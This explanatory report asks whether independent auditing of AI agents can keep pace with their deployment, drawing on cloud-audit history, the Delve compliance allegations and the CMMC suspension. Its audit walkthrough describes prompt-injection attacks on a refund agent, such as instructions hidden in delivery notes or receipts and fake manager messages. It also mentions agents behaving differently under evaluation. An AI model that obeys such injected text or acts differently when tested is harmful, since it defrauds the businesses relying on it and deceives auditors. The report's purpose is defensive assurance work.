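# Can independent AI security auditing grow fast enough for the deployment of AI agents?

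## What an audit of an AI agent involves

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, accounts or code, with limited human approval of each step. Most agents today run on a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, which chooses the agent's actions as well as generating text. Companies use agents to answer customers, write software, match invoices and manage their own IT. These tasks require access to data and passwords, and sometimes the authority to spend money. Customers, insurers and regulators with a stake in the result usually cannot inspect the agent themselves, so they look for someone independent who can.

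Suppose an online retailer has a customer-service agent that reads incoming messages, looks up the customer's account and issues refunds. It can refund up to $100 by itself, but anything larger needs approval from a member of staff. This arrangement is ordinary; an article on Stacker, a news-syndication site, gives the same $100 limit as an example of a sensible boundary. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists eight parts of an agent: a model, instructions, memory, planning, tools, protocols for communicating with tools and other agents, controls, and logging. A control is a measure that reduces a risk, such as the $100 limit. The retailer probably rents the model from an AI company and supplies most of the other parts itself.

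### Audits, certificates and accreditation

Assurance is any activity that gives others evidence that a system meets stated claims or criteria. A third-party audit is a form of assurance in which a body independent of both the system's maker and its user assesses the system against set criteria. If the retailer's own security team tests the refund agent, that is assurance but not a third-party audit.

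Not all writers use these terms this way. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) follows accounting, where an audit checks a company's records and assurance also examines the processes that produced them. Its "third party" only has to be outside the team that builds and runs the system, so it could be another department of the same company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) separates verification (confirming that a specific claim is true) from evaluation (measuring what a system does). An audit of the refund agent needs both. The auditor verifies that staff approve every refund above $100 and evaluates how easily a dishonest customer can talk the agent into breaking its rules.

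Certification is a formal statement by a third party that a person, organisation or product meets a standard. Accreditation is a formal check that a certifying or auditing body is itself competent and impartial. In Britain, the national accreditation service, UKAS, does this. "Certified" may describe a person who passed an auditing exam, an audit firm, or the refund agent itself, so a buyer has to check which. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) distinguishes between people, firms and products, and adds the certification of an assurance process, such as a method for testing bias. These are not interchangeable. A certified auditor can work for an unaccredited firm, and an accredited firm may have examined only how the retailer manages AI in general, without testing whether its agent issues refunds it shouldn't. Accountants also issue attestation reports, which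 are signed opinions on an organisation's controls. SOC 2 reports are the best-known kind.

### The audit, step by step

There is no settled procedure yet for auditing an AI agent. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes seven steps and works through them on paper for an agent that checks invoices. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) works out what evidence would settle the claims that companies commonly make. Combined with government guidance, these proposals give eight steps for auditing the refund agent.

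**Scope.** The auditor and the retailer agree on the version of the agent and the period the audit covers, and on the claims the auditor will check. Claims like "Our agent is safe" or "A person approves every large refund" are too vague. Zhao and colleagues consider a claim auditable only when it specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for deciding whether it holds. A usable version of the refund claim would be that every refund above $100 issued in March fell within an approval that a named employee had already given for that customer and that amount, under version 3 of the refund policy.

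The parties also agree on how much access the auditor gets, which can range from documents alone to the inner workings of the system. Assurance firms told the UK government that they often struggle to get the access they need, partly because clients worry about exposing trade secrets. The auditor also discloses who is paying. Usually the audited company chooses and pays its auditor, an arrangement known as "auditee pays". Ghanem and Al-Bander give this arrangement two points out of three for independence. They reserve the third point for auditors who are appointed and paid by someone else and have enforceable rights of access.

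**Permissions and identity.** The auditor next checks a list of every account, credential and tool the agent can use against what the job requires. IMDA recommends that each agent have its own verifiable identity, tied to a responsible person or department, and the minimum access its task needs. A refund agent that can also change customers' bank details fails this check, even if it has never changed any. The auditor then checks how the $100 limit is enforced. The limit is firm if the payment system itself rejects an unapproved $101 refund. A clever message may get round a limit that exists only in the agent's instructions, and IMDA advises companies to prefer firm limits.

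An agent can have a correct list of permissions and still fail to check them when it should. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, describes a scenario similar to the retailer's. A company adds a third-party scheduling component to its support-ticket agent and grants broad access at start-up. An attacker takes over the component. The agent relies on its stored authorisations instead of checking each request, and the attacker moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. An auditor has to watch live requests to catch this fault.

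**Logs.** To establish what the agent did in March, and not just what its configuration allowed, an auditor needs a record of its runs. The agent's own log is weak evidence because an auditor reading it can't tell whether a refund is missing. Zhao and colleagues prove this by comparing two possible versions of March with identical agent logs. In one, every large refund had approval. In the other, there was one more large refund, made without approval and omitted from the log. Any rule that reads only the log must give the same verdict on both, so it can never safely conclude that every large refund had approval. Digital signatures do not help, since they protect only the entries that exist. Zhao and colleagues cite an experiment by Dai and colleagues in which a tamper-evident chain over the log that an agent's software kept about itself caught none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications.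 A log kept outside that software caught all 28.

The auditor obtains the payment processor's records and matches them against the agent's log in both directions, then against the approvals. One large payment with no approval in a complete approval log contradicts the claim, while supporting it requires a match for every payment. If the retailer has lost part of the approval log, the correct verdict on those refunds is "undecidable", and the auditor reports the loss as a separate finding. A click on "confirm" in the agent's chat window does not count as approval. In a teaching case that Zhao and colleagues built from invented records, an agent emails a document after such a click, but the separate system that issues permissions has none on record for that email, which decides the case against the company. An approval for a refund would likewise have to name the customer and the amount, and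 be stored in a system that the agent does not write to.

Agent logs are slow to audit. The Australian Signals Directorate describes them as large, repetitive and loosely structured. *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), a draft in the format internet engineers use for proposed standards, adds that existing audit mechanisms often record isolated events but don't consistently link what the user wanted, who delegated the task, who authorised it and what happened.

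**Data flows.** The auditor traces everything the agent reads, because any of it may carry a prompt injection. A prompt injection is text hidden in what an agent reads that makes it follow an attacker's instructions. IMDA recommends taint tracing, which maps how untrusted data can move through the system. In the retailer's case, a customer might type an instruction into the delivery-notes field, where it has no effect until the agent opens the account weeks later. The map must also include other agents. In one of IMDA's examples, a support agent offers refunds to close complaints quickly while a revenue-protection agent blocks refunds above a threshold. Each may be working as designed, and an audit of either alone would miss the conflict.

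In **adversarial testing**, or red teaming, the tester attacks a system as an adversary would. Working in a copy of the retailer's system, the tester tries to extract money with false stories about broken goods, a $300 refund requested in three parts, a message that claims to be from a manager, and instructions hidden in an attached receipt. Testers increasingly use AI for this, and the choice of model matters because a trick that works on the agent tends to work on closely related models too. Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that an internal team using a second agent from the same model family would find and report 5.9% of the injection faults that the first agent had missed, compared with 77.3% for an outside firm using a different vendor's model, rule-based checks and tamper-resistant records. Both figures follow from assumed error rates, so they are better evidence for the ranking than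 for the size of the gap.

**Human approval points.** An auditor can easily confirm that large refunds go to a person, but it is harder to establish whether that person exercises any judgement. IMDA suggests tracking how often staff overrule the agent and how long they take. If the retailer's staff approved 2,000 refunds last month, refused none and spent three seconds on each, they are probably rubber-stamping. A low refusal rate could also mean that the agent proposes good refunds, so the auditor can test the staff by slipping in requests they ought to refuse. The auditor should also check whether the right actions require approval. Dayos, a Singapore software company in IMDA's case studies, sorted its internal IT requests by severity, reversibility and whether human review was feasible. Its agent handles 60% of requests alone, subject to an audit every two weeks, needs an engineer's approval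 for 30%, and may not touch the remaining 10%.

The audit report sets out the scope, the evidence, the faults and whatever the auditor could not determine. Ghanem and Al-Bander want a named human to sign the opinion and to have the authority to withhold it. They would let AI systems gather evidence but not issue the opinion. They also want the report to include three grades, each from 0 to 3, for who controls the auditor, how much technology the auditor shares with the agent, and how hard the evidence is to falsify. The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three. An audit would therefore score 0 if the auditor ran the retailer's own model over the agent's account of itself, even if a regulator had appointed the auditor.

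**Retest.** After the retailer fixes the faults, the auditor repeats the tests the agent failed and some it passed, because a new instruction that blocks one trick can make the agent vulnerable to another.

Much of this work is familiar. The Australian Signals Directorate treats AI systems as fundamentally IT systems that belong within existing security frameworks. But research for the UK government found that governance audits and technical assessments need different people, with governance audits relying more on leadership and strategy and technical assessments more on deep knowledge of complex AI systems. For the refund agent, the two kinds of work divide roughly as follows.

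| Step | An ordinary IT auditor can | Machine-learning or attack-testing skill goes into |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Fix the policy, period, records and decision rule | Knowing which components can change the agent's behaviour |
| Permissions and identity | Compare access with the job; test the $100 block | Spotting permissions that are dangerous only in combination |
| Logs | Match refunds to payments and approvals | Reconstructing why the agent acted |
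| Data flows | Map systems and personal data | Judging which text could steer the model |
| Adversarial testing | Run standard penetration tests on the surrounding systems | Nearly everything else |
| Human approval points | Sample approvals, refusals and response times | Writing bad requests that look plausible |
| Report | State scope, evidence and findings | Explaining how far test results carry over to live use |
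| Retest | Confirm fixes to settings and access | Repeating attacks after a change of model or instructions |

### Why agents are harder to audit than conventional software

One test usually shows whether a conventional refund form will accept $101, but an agent needs repeated tests because its outputs vary. The Australian Signals Directorate notes that identical prompts can lead to different actions because of randomness in the model, differences in context or changes in the environment. Suppose a trick works on one attempt in fifty. A tester who tries it twenty times has about a two-in-three chance of seeing nothing wrong. A 95% chance of catching it at least once takes about 150 tries, which a thief can make too.

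Behaviour also depends on what the agent reads, and nobody can list in advance everything that customers will write. Auditors reviewing access normally check what each user's account permits, but someone with no special rights can use the agent's rights by writing to it. Security specialists call this the "confused deputy" problem. A refund obtained this way appears in the records as a legitimate action by a trusted account. Tests can also mislead because agents built on language models may behave differently during an evaluation, as the Australian Signals Directorate points out.

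After an audit, the retailer may rewrite the agent's instructions or add a tool, and the company that supplies the underlying model may update or replace it. Brundage and colleagues write that a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks of the audit. They ask for "living assessments, not stale PDFs", in which each finding lists its assumptions and lapses when one of them stops being true. They are writing about audits of frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, but the same problem applies to the retailer's agent. In their view, an audit of a company that builds on another company's model is fully credible only if someone has also audited that model, and the retailer's auditor will seldom have the access to do so.

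### What "fast enough" means

Independent auditing keeps pace with agents only if there are enough auditors, they can find the faults that matter, and they renew their audits as quickly as the agents change.

Whether auditing can keep up depends on the number of auditors relative to the number of agents that someone wants checked. AI tools can help each auditor check more agents, but adding copies of an AI auditor helps less than it appears to, because the copies tend to make the same errors. Ghanem and Al-Bander use a formula from survey sampling in which *n* auditors whose errors have correlation ρ are equivalent to *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones. In an experiment they cite, nine language-model judges from seven model families were equivalent to about two independent judges, which implies a ρ of about 0.44. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent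 to only about 2.3 independent ones. Those judges were grading text, not auditing agents, so the figure is only a rough guide to how AI auditors would perform.

Auditors' skills matter as well as their number. British assurance firms told the UK government that they struggle to find staff with the full range of knowledge they need, and the government's research found no clear and accessible route into AI auditing. An auditor who can do only the checks in the middle column of the table may pass a refund agent even though a line in the delivery notes can make it pay out all the money it controls.

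The main weakness of a yearly certificate seems to be how rarely it is renewed. If the retailer changes its agent every month, the certificate describes an outdated version for most of the year. Brundage and colleagues would match the type of review to how fast things change: periodic deep reviews for slow-moving things such as governance, a new review after a major release or incident, and continuous automated monitoring for what changes daily.

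All three conditions depend on the same small pool of people. Moving from yearly to quarterly audits of the same depth quadruples the hours, and more thorough attack testing adds hours to each audit. Short courses could train more auditors, though perhaps not ones who can do attack testing. According to Brundage and colleagues, one of the field's most urgent challenges is to increase the supply of auditors quickly without lowering their quality.

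## How cloud security auditing grew: SOC 2, STAR and FedRAMP

Cloud computing raised much the same problem more than a decade before AI agents did. Companies began to keep their data on other companies' machines, which they could not inspect. Cloud auditing has since become a large business, and its history gives a rough idea of how long such a market takes to form.

### From SAS 70 to SOC 2

Amazon opened its storage service, S3, in March 2006 and began renting out computing power that August. Google followed with App Engine in 2008, and Microsoft started charging for Azure in early 2010. When customers asked these companies for proof of security, the best-known document available was an SAS 70 report.

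SAS 70, a 1992 standard from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), had little to do with security. It was meant for companies that outsource work affecting their accounts, such as payroll. An employer's auditor has to know that the payroll firm's figures are reliable, and one SAS 70 report saved every client's auditor a separate visit. The payroll firm chose its own control objectives, and its auditor tested against those. A cloud provider could do the same, and it did not have to include encryption, backups or its staff's access to customers' data. Google got a SAS 70 report for its office software in 2008, and Amazon got one for its cloud in 2009. In July 2010 the research firm Gartner warned buyers that SAS 70 was not proof of security.

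Security practitioners founded the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) in late 2008, and it published its first guidance in April 2009. In 2010 it added a list of cloud controls and the Certificate of Cloud Security Knowledge (CCSK), the first cloud security certificate for individuals. The CCSK is an open-book online exam, so a pass shows that someone knows the guidance, but not that they can audit a data centre. The CSA opened its public registry, STAR, in late 2011. At first providers posted their own answers to a questionnaire, and third-party STAR certification began in 2013.

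The AICPA replaced the misused SAS 70 with a family of System and Organization Controls (SOC) reports, which the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* dates to 2011. SOC 1 supported financial audits, as SAS 70 had. SOC 2 covered security and related matters, using common criteria for every company instead of objectives that each company chose for itself.

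The more specialised standards and qualifications took longer. ISO/IEC 27017, the international guidance on security controls for cloud services, came out in December 2015. That year the CSA and the training body (ISC)² also launched the Certified Cloud Security Professional (CCSP), which requires work experience as well as an exam. There was no credential specifically for cloud auditors until 2021, when the CSA and the auditors' association ISACA launched the Certificate of Cloud Auditing Knowledge (CCAK).

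| Milestone | Year | Years after launch (2006) | Years after wide use (2010) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First cloud security guidance (CSA) | 2009 | 3 | 1 before |
| First certificate for individuals (CCSK) | 2010 | 4 | 0 |
| First suitable audit report (SOC 2) | 2011 | 5 | 1 |
| First government-accredited assessors (FedRAMP) | 2012 | 6 | 2 |
| Working audit market | 2013 | 7 | 3 |
| International standard (ISO/IEC 27017) and CCSP | 2015 | 9 | 5 |
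| Credential for cloud auditors (CCAK) | 2021 | 15 | 11 |

Two of these dates are judgement calls. Wide use starts in 2010 because in December of that year the US government told its agencies to prefer cloud services where they could. The market counts as working from 2013, when buyers could ask for a cloud-specific report and several qualified firms competed to produce it. Moving either date by a year or two would not change the order of events much.

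The cloud auditing market operated for about eight years before anyone offered a credential for cloud auditors. Accountants and IT auditors learned the technology on the job, which was easier because a cloud provider's access lists, backups and change records resemble those of an ordinary IT department. A market for auditing AI agents could therefore form without a settled qualification, though buyers would find it harder to tell which auditors are competent.

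### What a SOC 2 report contains

Suppose the retailer from the previous section runs its refund agent on a cloud provider's servers and asks the provider for its SOC 2 report. The report opens with the auditor's opinion, followed by a signed statement from the provider's managers, their description of the system, and a list of controls. It can cover five subjects: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A company may choose any combination, so the audits of two companies that both "have SOC 2" may have covered quite different things.

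A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually three to twelve months, and lists the auditor's tests and their results. For example, a company may require that staff who leave lose their access within a day. For a Type 1 report, the auditor checks that the rule exists and that the process behind it could work. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also picks a sample of people who left during the period and checks when each account was closed. If three of the 25 accounts sampled stayed open for a month, the auditor records an exception. The overall opinion may still be clean if other controls made up for the lapse, so the retailer has reason to read the test results as well as the opinion.

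Even a good Type 2 report covers only specific controls over a limited period and was never a guarantee of security, as Jeff Brown, a faculty member at the security research firm IANS, points out in IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026).

Only a licensed certified public accountant (CPA) may sign a SOC 2 report. Amy Pawlicki, an AICPA vice-president, explained in the Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* that state laws reserve this kind of work, known as "attest" services, for CPAs. She also objects to the phrase "SOC 2 certified", since the report is an accountant's opinion and offers the same level of assurance as a financial audit. New York law requires the licensee to be independent, according to the state's Education Department (NYSED, 2026). The state also runs a mandatory peer review programme,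 in which other accountants inspect a sample of a firm's work.

Because a SOC 2 report needs a CPA's signature, the supply of reports depends on how many CPAs are willing to sign them, although a firm can employ security specialists who are not CPAs to do the testing. An accounting firm could staff an audit of an AI agent the same way, with red teamers working under a CPA who understands enough to supervise them.

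### FedRAMP and its queue

The US government went further than private buyers and required the auditors to be accredited. In December 2011 it set up FedRAMP, a programme that lets a cloud provider put a service through one security assessment and show the result to every federal agency. The provider documents how the service meets a fixed list of controls, more than 300 for a service of moderate sensitivity. A third-party assessment organisation (3PAO), which the provider chooses and pays, tests the controls and tries to break in. An agency then decides whether to accept the remaining risk and authorise the service. After that, the provider reports vulnerabilities every month and a 3PAO assesses the service again every year.

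FedRAMP named its first nine third-party assessment organisations (3PAOs) in May 2012 and granted its first authorisation that December. A2LA, an independent accreditation body, took over vetting assessors in 2013. There were about 40 assessors by the early 2020s. The number of authorised services reached roughly 100 in 2018, 200 in late 2020 and 300 in 2023.

Agencies reused the assessments. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, counted 926 authorisations by individual agencies in July 2019, up from 390 two years earlier. FedRAMP had fewer than 200 services on its list at the time, so each assessment served more than four agencies on average. But 15 of the 24 agencies surveyed admitted using some cloud services that had not gone through FedRAMP.

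FedRAMP was slow, but a shortage of assessors does not seem to have been the main reason. A provider first had to find an agency willing to sponsor it or win one of about a dozen places a year with a board drawn from three departments. After the assessment, the provider waited for FedRAMP's small staff to review its package, and by early 2025 that wait could exceed a year. FedRAMP authorised about 50 services in fiscal year 2024, little more than one per accredited assessor. A few large firms do much of the assessment work, so some assessors were busier than this average. Still, when the General Services Administration, the agency that runs FedRAMP, concentrated on the review queue in 2025, it reported cutting the wait to about five weeks. It authorised more than 100 services that fiscal year, over twice as many as the year before, with much the same pool of assessors.

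In March 2025 the agency also announced a redesign called FedRAMP 20x, which began with low-risk services. A provider no longer needs a sponsor. It shows that it achieves a shorter set of security outcomes, using continuous automated checks where possible, instead of writing an explanation for each control. The stated aim was to automate checks for more than 80% of the requirements. Assessors spend less time on documents and screenshots and more on whether the provider's automated checks work. This takes fewer hours of routine labour but requires people who can read code and system configurations.

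### Faster and cheaper reports

SOC 2 had no government review queue to slow its growth. As more customers demanded the reports, software companies built tools to help produce them faster. Staff once had to send auditors dozens of screenshots, but the tools connect to a company's systems and collect the evidence in one place. This can save a lot of work without weakening the audit. Selling these tools has also become a sizeable industry. Sacra's investor research report *$300M/year SOC 2 for AI* puts Vanta's annual recurring revenue at about $220 million at the time of its 2025 funding round, and its rival Drata's at $98 million in January 2025.

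Most of these vendors are not accounting firms and cannot sign a report. According to the Journal of Accountancy, some therefore refer customers to networks of accountants they have built up, often at small firms and sometimes with overseas operations. Dozens of vendors now compete, and some promise results in weeks or hours. Sean Linton, who chairs the AICPA's working group on SOC 2, describes intense pressure on fees at mid-sized accounting firms. Terry O'Brien, a director at the audit firm Schellman, complains of reports so alike that any five from the same source differ only in the client's logo.

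Referrals make the "auditee pays" problem worse. An auditor who reports awkward findings normally risks losing one client, but if a software vendor refers most of the auditor's clients, those findings could cost the firm most of its income. The Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements*, an April 2026 article on ethics, lists contract terms that should worry an accountant, including terms that let the vendor set the audit fee as part of a package, fix the deadline, sit in on the auditor's discussions with the client, or charge the auditor for access to the evidence.

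The AICPA publishes the journal, and the auditors it quotes have a commercial reason to be alarmed because they compete with the cheap providers. But their account of the marketing is easy to confirm. Delve, a compliance start-up, advertised that it would handle everything from finding the auditor to delivering an "exception-free" SOC 2 report. In *AI agents that run compliance for you*, it told small teams that they could become compliant after as little as 15 hours in its software. The AICPA's ethics code bars accountants from guaranteeing a clean result or letting a vendor do so for them.

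### The allegations against Delve

Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar founded Delve in 2023 after dropping out of MIT. The company went through the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, raised money at a $300 million valuation in July 2025 and claimed more than 1,000 customers. On March 18, 2026, an anonymous writer using the name DeepDelver accused Delve of faking compliance for hundreds of its customers. In *The Delve Scandal*, an article for the business magazine Inc., Sherry traced the accusation to December 2025, when clients received an email with a spreadsheet that allegedly contained hundreds of leaked audit reports.

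DeepDelver alleged that 493 of the 494 SOC 2 reports in the leak shared nearly identical text, including the same grammatical errors. All 259 Type 2 reports among them allegedly contained the same auditor's conclusions word for word, including one sentence with a word missing. The writer also claimed that conclusions were ready before the observation periods ended, that Delve invented evidence of board meetings and tests, and that it steered customers to overseas firms that signed whatever they received. Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, reports a further allegation that customers' public "trust pages" went live as soon as the customers first logged in.

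Delve denied the accusations in a reply on March 20, saying that it does not issue audit reports and that independent auditors are responsible for the opinions. It described its pre-written material as templates that customers were supposed to review and change, and said some overlap is normal when companies adopt the same set of controls. It also said that customers could bring their own auditor and that other compliance platforms used the firms in its network. In a video on April 3, the founders called the posts a smear campaign and a targeted cyberattack by a malicious actor, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory, which Kocalar described as parting ways. According to a timeline carried by Infinity Compliance, Kaushik apologised on April 4 for gaps in operations during rapid growth and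 offered every customer a free new audit and penetration test from a new network of auditors.

The press reports from March and April 2026 describe accusations and replies, but no finding by a court or regulator. The accuser is anonymous, and some observers suspected a link to a competitor. Identical wording is weaker evidence than it seems, because accountants follow model language when they write a clean opinion. A shared grammatical error suggests a shared template, which is not fraud by itself. The claim about timing is much more serious, because nobody can honestly conclude that a control worked throughout a period that has not ended.

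Some customers had their controls reviewed. Wispr Flow, which makes dictation software, began an internal audit and said it had found gaps between its policies and what it had implemented. Bland, which builds AI agents for phone calls, hired an independent auditor to review its controls. The gaps Wispr Flow reported are far from proof that anyone fabricated evidence, but a SOC 2 examination is supposed to find such gaps.

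The case also showed how little recipients had checked these reports. If the leaked reports are genuine, hundreds of companies gave nearly identical documents to customers who had asked for independent assurance, and apparently few objected. A business customer normally sees one supplier's report at a time, so it can't notice repetition that shows up only when several reports are compared.

### The AICPA's response and the 2026 revision

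The AICPA says in *System and Organization Controls* that it is looking into anonymous allegations about a compliance vendor, which it does not name. It can act against its own members and refer unlicensed practitioners to state boards. It has also changed its advice to peer reviewers. The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* explains that reading one SOC 2 file is often not enough to catch mass-produced work. If deadlines look unreasonable or there are other warning signs, the reviewer may now compare several files, often about five, from different partners. Identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests suggest that the work does not meet professional standards. From June 1, 2026, AICPA staff planned to contact the leaders of upcoming reviews at firms that do SOC 2 work.

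This is a sensible way to catch copied reports, but peer reviewers will never visit accountants who sign such reports without being in peer review, or people who sign without a licence. Pawlicki says both groups are breaking state law.

In October 2026 the AICPA also proposed new SOC 2 criteria. Umesh (2026), in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*, reports that the draft merges overlapping criteria, drops some and adds others. It also introduces "points of focus" on AI, including prompt manipulation, data poisoning, model monitoring, training data management and the risks of automated decisions. The AICPA is accepting comments until January 15, 2027. In November it published a companion proposal on how companies should describe their systems, according to O'Bannon (2026) in *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*.

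A point of focus helps an auditor apply a criterion but is less binding than the criterion itself. In 2022 the AICPA updated its points of focus to address new technological threats and left the criteria unchanged (EY, 2022). If the AI material remains only in the points of focus, auditors will have a reason to ask about prompt injection, but a company could probably still get a clean report without anyone having tested its agent by attacking it.

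If approved, the new criteria would apply to engagements that start on or after December 31, 2027, about 14 months after the draft, with earlier use allowed. The previous full revision was slower. The AICPA published its draft in September 2016 (IAS Plus, *AICPA Proposed Revision of Trust Services Criteria*, 2017), and reporting periods had to follow the revised guide from December 16, 2018 (Cherry Bekaert, *AICPA Updates SOC 2 Guide and Issues Description Criteria*, 2019). Even on the faster schedule, a Type 2 report covering a full year from the end of 2027 would not reach customers until about the start of 2029. The AICPA is also piloting a separate assurance certification for AI systems and agents with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, October 2026).

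### What carries over to agents

Much of the cloud auditor's method applies directly to the refund agent's permissions, logs and approvals. In cloud computing, a large buyer also set common requirements and insisted on accredited assessors, which gave firms a reason to train people. A government or a group of big insurers could do the same for AI agents.

Audits of AI agents are harder to reuse than audits of cloud services. Thousands of customers rent essentially the same storage service, so one audit can serve them all. A vendor that sells a standard agent could share a report in the same way, but that report would leave out the instructions, tools and refund limits that the retailer has given its own agent. Agents could therefore need far more separate audits than cloud services did, even if each audit were no more difficult.

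A Type 2 report also suits some of an agent's controls badly because it relies on past operation as evidence. This works well for closing old accounts, since staff leave all the time and each departure leaves a record. But a defence against prompt injection may go a whole year without facing a competent attack. An auditor who samples that year's records will find no failures, and the retailer will learn very little about how the defence would handle a real attack. The auditor has to create the attacks, as FedRAMP's assessors do when they try to break in. FedRAMP 20x, with its continuous automated checks, is closer to what a frequently changing agent needs than a yearly SOC 2 report is, but its checks deal mostly with system configuration and would not reveal how a model responds to a cleverly worded message.

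A working market for cloud audits took seven years to develop after the first big cloud services launched. If agents are counted from 2025, the same pace would produce a market for agent audits in 2032. It may develop faster, since the accounting firms, accreditation bodies and compliance software already exist. But the compliance software could also fill the market with cheap agent audits before many buyers can tell a thorough audit from a template.

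## Audit mandates that came before the auditors: CMMC, New York City and the EU

Accountants learned to do cloud audits as demand for them grew over several years. Governments can create demand much faster by requiring audits by law or contract. The US Department of Defense, New York City and the European Union have all tried this with security or AI audits, and each wrote its rules before there was a ready supply of auditors.

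### CMMC: strict entry and a long queue

Defence contractors hold a lot of sensitive but unclassified material, such as technical drawings. The Department of Defense, now also called the Department of War, has long required companies with this material to meet 110 security requirements, but for years it mostly took their word that they did. In 2019 its inspector general found that contractors were not meeting the requirements consistently. The department set up the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2020 to check compliance, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO).

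CMMC has three levels. At Level 1, companies with only routine contract information assess themselves each year against 15 basic requirements. Level 2 covers the 110 requirements. Some Level 2 companies may assess themselves, but those with defence-related sensitive information need an audit by an approved outside firm every three years. At Level 3, which is for the most critical information, government assessors check 24 further requirements.

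Becoming a CMMC auditor is hard. An assessment firm needs authorisation from The Cyber AB, the nonprofit accreditation body under contract to the department. The firm must also pass a Level 2 assessment of its own systems by the government. An individual first qualifies as a CMMC professional and then as a certified assessor. To lead an audit, an assessor needs five years of cybersecurity experience, five of management and three of auditing or assessment, plus a recognised qualification. Assessors also undergo a government background investigation that takes several months. In its response to the department's request for ideas on reform, The Cyber AB (2026) calls these investigations a bottleneck and points out that FedRAMP, the federal cloud programme, does not require them for assessors of low- and moderate-risk services.

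Even so, the supply of auditors grew quickly. GAO reports 92 authorised firms and 633 certified assessors in December 2025, 290 of whom could lead an audit. By August 2026 The Cyber AB counted more than 110 firms and more than 1,100 assessors, so the number of assessors had grown by over 70% in about eight months.

About 200,000 companies supply the Defense Department. In its final rule, the department estimated that some 76,000 of them would need an outside assessment, at $104,670 to $117,768 each, according to the law firm Pillsbury's *DoD CMMC Phase II*. Todd Gagnon of ISACA, which now certifies CMMC assessors, put the number needing Level 2 certification above 100,000, SC Media reported. Only 1,074 companies had a certificate at the end of March 2026, according to the compliance software vendor Secureframe's *CMMC News 2026* (2026). About 2,000 had one by mid-August.

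Those figures imply about 200 new certificates a month in the spring and summer of 2026. At that pace, certifying the remaining 74,000 companies would take about 30 years. If 76,000 companies each need an audit every three years, auditors have to complete about 2,100 a month, or ten times as many. *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) reports that executives were already complaining of long waits in May 2026.

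The Cyber AB, however, predicted enough capacity by the end of 2028, when the phase-in was due to finish. This is plausible if the number of assessors keeps growing as it did between December and August, which would bring it to about 7,600 by then. Each audit requires three certified assessors, one of whom does quality assurance, so 7,600 people would make about 2,500 teams. Each team would have to complete ten audits a year, compared with the seven or eight that the 2026 figures imply. The forecast is weakest in assuming that such growth can last more than two further years in a field where employers already compete for experienced staff.

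### How the November 2026 phase came to be suspended

The department planned to introduce the requirements in four phases. Self-assessments began to appear in contracts on November 10, 2025. Outside audits at Level 2 were to follow on November 10, 2026, and government assessments at Level 3 a year later. By November 10, 2028, all of the department's contracts would require one of the three levels, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026). The audit could become a condition of new contracts starting on the 2026 date, so the 76,000 companies did not all have to be ready that day.

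GAO had warned in March 2026 that the department had no documented plan for a shortage of assessors. Officials replied that they could not control the size of the private market and that they could waive the audit requirement where necessary. GAO objected that waivers would not address the shortage and, if used often, could undermine the programme. The department accepted GAO's recommendation to plan for such risks.

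Four months later, the Department of War suspended the audits. Its release of July 13, 2026, *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), halted the November phase and all later ones, kept the self-assessments, and ordered a 60-day review. In a statement carried by MeriTalk, the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, blamed prohibitive costs, complex timelines and "severe shortages in third-party assessment capacity". According to the legal blog Byte Back (2026), a companion memo required contracting officers to remove the outside-audit requirements from new solicitations, and from existing contracts at the next option period or administrative change.

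The case for suspension rested on cost as well as the shortage of auditors. The Small Business Administration estimated that certification could cost a small firm about $593,800 with an outside audit and $388,600 with a self-assessment, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). On those figures, a firm would still pay about two-thirds of the total without an outside audit, because most of the money goes on meeting the security requirements. More auditors might have lowered the price of an audit, but the programme would still have been expensive. A Senate bill offered grants of up to $100,000 for assessments, with a total budget of $50 million, enough for 500 grants of the full amount.

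The department received more than 1,100 responses to its request for ideas, and over half supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). Contractors who find the audits expensive had an obvious reason to respond. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that the review's task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps by late October. The phase due to begin on November 10 did not start.

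### What happens without the outside audit

For now the department relies on self-assessments and a limited number of government inspections, which is close to the earlier approach whose poor results led to CMMC. *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Poireault, 2026) reports that contractors' self-assessment scores have reached a record high, but that contractors doubt the scores are accurate. In one extreme case described by Secureframe, government assessors gave the contractor LOGZONE a score of −170 on a scale from −203 to 110. In June 2026 the company agreed to pay $507,144 to settle allegations that it had made false claims about its security.

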